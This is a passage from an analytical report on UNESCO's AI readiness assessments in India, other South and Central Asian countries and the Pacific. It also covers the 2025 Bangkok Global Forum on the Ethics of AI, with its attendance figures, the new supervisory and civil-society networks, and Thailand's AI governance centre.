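India held five consultations, two of them in New Delhi and the others in Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Guwahati. According to India's Press Information Bureau (2025), more than 200 experts attended the last one, on 3 June 2025, and more than 600 people took part across all five. The law firm Ikigai Law worked with UNESCO and the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the project.

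The work in India took eighteen months. UNESCO and the information technology ministry launched the report on 16 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, so India had no published findings at the end of 2025.

UNESCO (2026) credits India with 16 percent of the world's AI talent and more than 86,000 AI patents filed since 2010. It also praises India's work on multilingual AI and digital public services. The patent figure counts filings rather than grants, and neither number measures how well India protects the people AI systems are used on.

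India governs AI through general laws, sector standards and voluntary guidelines. People consulted for the assessment supported the government's principles-based approach but wanted a clearer review of what existing rules fail to cover, according to Telecom Live's *UNESCO flags inclusion, governance gaps in India’s AI readiness*. The assessors therefore recommended a comprehensive legal review.

This result is slightly odd because the RAM already has a whole dimension on law. But its questions mostly cover which laws and policies exist, and working out how dozens of them apply to a hospital's diagnostic system or a bank's lending model is a much larger job.

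Smaller cities have yet to benefit fully from India's investment in data centres and subsidised computing (Outlook Business' *Tier II and III cities lag in AI awareness*). The assessors also worried that AI could widen inequality among informal workers. They recommended a national platform to help workers move between jobs (Outlook Business' *AI Report Flags Job Disruption Risks, Recommends National Workforce Transition Platform*). Informal workers may be the hardest to reach through such a platform, since many have no employer to enrol them.

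The assessors also recommend guidelines for applying ethical principles, wider access to datasets through the government's AIKosh platform, attention to the environmental impact of AI infrastructure, and better coordination between the national government and the states.

UNESCO says the report makes particular institutions responsible for carrying out its recommendations. This is useful because recommendations are easy to ignore when no one is responsible for them. But neither UNESCO's announcement nor the summary in CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* names the institutions. The names matter most for coordination with the states, which a national ministry cannot do alone.

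### Bhutan, Nepal, Sri Lanka and Pakistan

UNDP and Bhutan's GovTech Agency, not UNESCO, produced Bhutan's AI readiness assessment in 2024. Adhikari and colleagues report that the government scored 3.2 out of 5 as a user of AI and 2.9 for enabling others to use it, while the country scored 1.8 for ethical AI. In the assessment, 86 percent of respondents did not know of any international initiatives on AI ethics, which would include UNESCO's Recommendation.

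Nepal had no readiness assessment when Adhikari and colleagues wrote in 2026, but it had adopted a national AI policy in 2025. The policy included plans for a regulation council, a national AI centre and 5,000 skilled AI workers within five years. Nepal lacks baseline figures, such as how many teachers have AI training, so it will struggle to show whether the policy has improved matters.

The status of assessments in Sri Lanka and Pakistan is unconfirmed. Adhikari and colleagues leave both countries out of their comparison, but either may still have begun an assessment.

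### Central Asia

Uzbekistan got furthest in Central Asia. On 25 August 2025 the project's steering committee met at the Ministry of Digital Technologies and heard preliminary results for all five dimensions of the assessment. Speakers included an official from the presidential administration, the ministry's first deputy minister and UNESCO's country representative (IT Park Uzbekistan's *Artificial intelligence readiness assessment in Uzbekistan* (2025)). The committee planned to involve more people and discussed possible changes to the timetable, according to UzDaily's *Ministry of Digital Technologies and UNESCO Present Preliminary Results* (2025). Neither source includes the results.

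Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the international expert overseeing the work, presented Uzbekistan's findings at a side event during UNESCO's General Conference in Samarkand that November. But Yuldoshev's *Uzbekistan's AI implementation and development strategy reviewed* mostly describes a presidential decree on AI. The decree calls for at least 100 AI projects and 15 university laboratories by the end of 2026, and for more than $1 billion in foreign investment by 2030. These are government targets, not the assessors' views on Uzbekistan's laws or safeguards.

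Uzbekistan completed much of the process, but no final report appears to have been published, so outsiders cannot compare the findings with the decree.

The Uzbek government has said more about a different assessment. In April 2026 it credited its work with Oxford Insights, the consultancy behind the Government AI Readiness Index, with helping to produce documents on AI ethics, public procurement and data exchange (Government of Uzbekistan, *Uzbekistan Advances 25 Positions in Global AI Readiness Ranking*, 2026). It also celebrated a rise of 25 places in a global ranking. UNESCO's method does not produce a ranking, which may make it less attractive to a government that wants visible progress. Because UNESCO's work overlaps in subject with that of Oxford Insights, it is also difficult to attribute any new Uzbek rules on AI ethics to UNESCO.

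UNESCO did not launch Kazakhstan's assessment until 2026, and there are no findings yet. The launch took place at Astana Hub, a technology centre in the capital (Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment initiative*), and AI Spectrum India reported it on 25 May. The National Stakeholder Team includes the ministries for AI, finance, labour, culture and science, as well as business associations, universities and the women's technology organisation Technowomen, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Implements UNESCO Best International Practices in Artificial Intelligence*. Having the finance ministry on the team could help later, because many recommendations in other countries need funding.

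There is no sign of a UNESCO assessment in Kyrgyzstan or Tajikistan. Both have had some outside scrutiny of their AI governance through the Global Index on Responsible AI, a separate ranking by the Global Center on AI Governance (The Times of Central Asia, *Responsible AI Rankings*, 2024).

### The Pacific

No Pacific island state is known to have begun a UNESCO assessment. Tonga, Fiji, Samoa and Vanuatu have each had a Digital Readiness Assessment, which UNDP's *The Pacific's Stake in Shaping AI's Future* describes as groundwork for adopting AI. These assessments cover digital development in general and do not use UNESCO's method.

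UNESCO has not publicly explained the gap. The most relevant evidence is that in July 2025 no Pacific island country had published a national AI strategy, though Fiji and Papua New Guinea were working on theirs, and that the region lacked the institutions, rules and technical capacity to protect people from harmful uses of AI (Devpolicy Blog's *Bridging the divide* (2025)).

According to the International Science Council (2026), academics and civil society groups in Fiji worry that nobody in the country can properly audit imported AI systems. The University of the South Pacific teaches some machine learning and data science, but postgraduate opportunities are scarce. The few people qualified to carry out an assessment probably have many other demands on their time.

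These conditions make an assessment harder, but they do not fully explain why there has been none in the Pacific. Cambodia, Laos and the Maldives all began theirs without a finished AI strategy, and the Maldives is also a small island state with a dispersed population. UNESCO allows several countries to share one consultant, which would seem to suit the Pacific. Because the process is voluntary, the outcome may have depended on whether any Pacific government asked for an assessment, and there is no public record of whether any did.

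Other organisations have begun to fill part of the gap. Standards Australia is running a project on responsible AI in Fiji, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Solomon Islands, Tonga and Vanuatu, with Australian government funding (Standards Australia's *Responsible adoption of AI in the Pacific*). It aims to support AI policy and procurement and to raise awareness of international standards. The International Science Council considers UNESCO's Recommendation a useful template for Fiji. Fiji could adapt it without an assessment, but would then have to find out for itself which of its laws and institutions fall short.

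## How did the assessments lead up to the Bangkok forum, and what did it produce?

UNESCO launched the RAM at the first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, in Prague in December 2022. By the time it held the third forum, in Bangkok in June 2025, several governments in the region were finishing their assessments, including the host, Thailand.

### From Prague to Bangkok

The theme in Prague was "Ensuring inclusion in the AI world". Speakers compared national approaches to regulation and discussed how the Recommendation could support the European Union's plans, according to MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority.

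ITEdgeNews (2023) reported that UNESCO had promised a report on the lessons of preparing the RAM, to inform the second forum's discussions in Slovenia, and an online observatory for the country reports "in the coming weeks". When the forum met near Kranj on 5 and 6 February 2024, UNESCO was still setting up the observatory with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, and the International Telecommunication Union, according to GOV.SI (2024), the Slovenian government's website. More than 600 people from almost 70 countries attended the forum, according to GOV.SI's *Slovenia hosts the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

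The Bangkok forum was the first held in Asia and the Pacific. The European Union paid for the Thai assessment and, according to DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, has co-funded the forums since 2024. Saudi Arabia hosted the fourth forum in Riyadh in September 2026. At the opening, UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, said that governance was struggling to keep pace with AI (Xinhua, *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance*, 2026).

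### What counts as participating?

UNESCO counted 50 participating countries in 2023 and more than 70 by June 2025. The 2023 figure covered countries "engaged with UNESCO in the implementation" of the RAM, a description that could include governments that had only agreed to take part.

ITEdgeNews lists 27 of the 50, including Gabon, India and the Maldives. Gabon carried out its assessment in 2024, according to a UNESCO text in SUFE's *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa* (2026). India and the Maldives cannot have made much progress in 2023 either, if they had started at all, given how long their assessments took and when they ended.

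Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, gave the 2025 figure in a speech in Bangkok. The Nation's *UNESCO chief praises Thailand as cultural hub embracing ethical AI balance* (2025) describes the countries, seven of them in ASEAN, as "currently applying" the method. But the seven almost certainly include Indonesia, which had finished its assessment more than eight months earlier, so the total seems to include completed assessments too.

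UNESCO does not appear to have published a higher figure since. The rise from 50 shows that more governments became interested, but not how many had finished their assessments, which matters more to anyone who wants to use the findings.

### How Thailand came to host

UNESCO (2024) scheduled the forum's launch event in Bangkok for the afternoon of 4 December 2024, the same day Thailand launched its own assessment. Three ministries were hosting partners: digital economy, education, and higher education and science.

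There seems to be no public explanation of why Thailand hosted the forum. The Thai government treated the assessment as evidence of its competence. The digital economy minister, Prasert Jantararuangthong, said that Thailand's alignment with UNESCO's framework reflected its capability to develop responsible AI, according to the Bangkok Post's *Ministers pledge to make Thailand an AI learning hub*. This claim was premature, because the assessment had barely begun and the assessors later found few binding rules for AI.

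Thailand wanted to become a "learning hub" for AI governance and to help developing countries build their capacity. Its higher education and science ministry also planned to add 30,000 engineering-level AI workers in three years and generate AI innovations worth 40 billion baht. During the forum, the government held Bangkok AI Week, with exhibitions by start-ups and technology companies.

UNESCO's aims were closer to the assessments' original purpose. According to ASPBAE, a regional association for adult education, UNESCO wanted to share lessons from national AI policies, give ministers practical options and help member states build institutions. The host's own assessment was in progress, so UNESCO could use it as an example.

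The Thai report came out on the third day of the forum. The organisers probably treated the forum as a deadline, which may partly explain why Thailand finished much faster than India. India is also a much larger country to assess.

### The forum

The forum ran from 24 to 27 June 2025 under the theme "Ethical Governance of AI in Motion". The first day included a ministerial dialogue and side events. Azoulay and Thailand's prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, opened the main programme on 25 June. Azoulay warned that AI could widen the gap between people who benefit from it and those left behind. Paetongtarn called for action against deepfakes and for retraining workers.

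She also promoted Thailand's investments, including more than $15.4 billion for infrastructure, according to The Nation's *Thailand unveils AI ethics centre, pledges major investment at UNESCO forum* (2025). One target was 90,000 AI professionals, which is more than the shortage of 80,000 in the Thai report but may include people already working in the field.

Paetongtarn said Thailand was developing a tool to track how UNESCO's member states carry out the Recommendation. The tool was more ambitious than the dashboard in the Thai report, which was meant for Thailand's own plan. No international version appears to have been released since.

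The assessments had their own plenary session, on how countries could move from an assessment to stronger institutions, technical capacity and skills. Maki Katsuno-Hayashikawa, the director of UNESCO's Jakarta office, moderated it. Another 22 sessions covered subjects such as health, disability, the courts and neurotechnology.

UNESCO has cited "global peer review" at the forum as a check on the assessments, but few reports from the region were public when it opened. Indonesia's was the only final report from South or Southeast Asia that was certainly public by then. Bangladesh had posted a draft. The Thai and Cambodian reports came out around the time of the forum, and the others followed. Delegates may have discussed unpublished findings, but there is no public record of what they questioned or whether any report changed as a result.

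The role of small island states in Bangkok is also poorly documented. ITEdgeNews lists 27 countries in the 2023 count, and eight of them are small island developing states, including Barbados, Mauritius and Timor-Leste. None of the eight is in the Pacific, where no assessment is known to have begun.

### How many people attended?

The organisers had expected more than 800 people. ASPBAE and Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation* report over 1,200 participants from 88 countries. But IRCAI, an AI research centre in Slovenia under UNESCO's auspices, gives more than 2,700 from 90 countries in *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* (2026). A release from Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), in IPST's *H.E. Prime Minister Paetongtarn Positions Thailand as Regional Leader in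 Ethical AI* (2025), puts the number of countries at 104.

None of these organisations explains the differences. The larger attendance figure covers almost the same number of countries, so it may include online participants or local visitors to related events. ETDA published its figure during the forum and may have counted registrations. Even the lowest figure is twice the attendance in Kranj.

### Two new networks

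UNESCO launched the Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities on 26 June. It had developed the network with national regulators, including the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure. Members had discussed their priorities at a closed session two days earlier, according to Luxembourg's data protection commission (CNPD, 2025).

In January 2026, CNPD announced that it had become the network's co-chair (*Announcement*, 2026). Saudi Arabia joined the network in Paris (Alriyadh Daily, *Saudi Arabia Joins UNESCO Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities*), and the Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that the country's data and AI authority took part in the network's first high-level meeting.

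Membership was still low in parts of Africa. On 31 March 2026 UNESCO supported an information session in Gabon, where one of its officials said Gabon would be the first French-speaking African member if it joined.

The network's documented activity so far has mostly been meetings, elections and recruitment. It also promises training, case studies and standard tools for supervisors, but there is little public evidence yet that it has changed how any regulator works. It could still be useful to countries with few AI rules, such as Laos, because they could join through a body responsible for data protection, cybersecurity or digital policy without first creating an AI regulator.

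A second network, for civil society organisations and academics, also began on 26 June. At the launch, it presented an initial work plan and invited others to join, according to Globethics (2025), an ethics organisation and founding member. The network's later activity is much harder to trace. Charities and academics often need separate funding to take part in such a network, while regulators can do so as part of their jobs.

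### Thailand's AI Governance Practice Center

Thailand's main announcement was the AI Governance Practice Center, a regional centre for training, certification and research. Accounts differ on how far along it was. Prasert "formally proposed" it on 24 June, according to The Reporter Asia's *Thailand Proposes Regional AI Governance Hub at UNESCO Forum* (2025), but a day later ETDA announced the centre's official launch. ETDA also reported that Paetongtarn and Azoulay had agreed to make it a UNESCO regional partner for carrying out the Recommendation.

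A year later, "proposed" looks like the better description. According to Thailand4's *ETDA Launches AI Governance Week 2026 From Policy to Practice* (2026), ETDA's AI Governance Center, which has existed since 2022, was still "set to become" the practice centre in June 2026. ETDA was also seeking recognition as a UNESCO Category 2 centre, a status for institutions that work under UNESCO's auspices but are not part of it, and expected the process to last until early 2028.

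Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs nevertheless reports that Prasert's successor, Chaichanok Chidchob, cited the centre's establishment at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026.

Meanwhile, ETDA trained 100 secondary school teachers in AI ethics and adapted UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment into a playbook for schools after a student used generative AI to alter a classmate's picture, according to GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies*. It also has an initial group of 40 trainers and wants the programme to reach 3,000 executives by 2027.

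The regional work is less developed. ETDA planned a master class for participants from ten countries, and IRCAI took part in the practice centre's annual conference (IRCAI, 2026), but neither amounts to sustained help for a neighbouring government.

ETDA's most important proposal is to make its AI governance guidelines compulsory for state agencies. This would partly address the Thai assessors' finding that the existing guidelines were not binding. The proposal still needed approval, however, and GovInsider does not connect it to the assessment.

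### The research proceedings

The research proceedings are the most clearly finished outcome. IRCAI and UNESCO issued a worldwide call for papers before the forum, and UNESCO had published the resulting 36 abstracts by 28 January 2026. One track covered technical aspects of AI governance, and the other drew on social science, public policy, law and philosophy. Twelve papers received awards or honourable mentions, which is a generous share. Abstracts also rarely give enough detail to judge the methods, so the proceedings are mainly useful as a guide to who is working on what.

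### Reservations about the approach

The most detailed reservations came from two linked side events organised by Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok and the BRIDGES coalition, a sustainability group with ties to UNESCO. According to BRIDGES, one event, on AI ethics in a "fractured world", covered who benefits from AI and who is excluded.

The organisers' joint statement, BRIDGES's *Seeding Ethical AI Stewardship for Shared Global Futures*, argues that technical rules and high-level policies are not enough. It calls for communities to have a say in how others use their data, for local and indigenous knowledge to shape AI systems, and for limits on AI's environmental impact.

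This criticism partly applies to the assessments. The RAM includes questions about material in indigenous languages, but the National Stakeholder Teams consist mostly of institutions and organised groups. An informal worker treated unfairly by an AI system would probably need one of those groups to raise the problem.

The statement rejects a single model of AI ethics but also calls for harmonised legal frameworks, and it does not explain what should happen when local values conflict with the shared rules.

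They want to strengthen UNESCO's role as a "neutral convener". Globethics says its head, Fadi Daou, helped draft the statement. At the launch of the civil society network, he said more bluntly that the debate around AI was "deeply entrenched in power dynamics" (Globethics).

Discussions involving Caitlin Corrigan of IEAI, an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, also led to calls for more attention to harms that mainly affect women, and for data on gender gaps in AI itself rather than in science and technology generally. The Maldives' figures on women graduates, for example, cover science and engineering as a whole, so they do not show how many women are training to work on AI.

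The BRIDGES partners promised to explore how their ideas could help UNESCO refine the RAM. UNESCO does not seem to have replied publicly, and until it publishes a revised questionnaire, there is no way to tell whether it has adopted any of their proposals.
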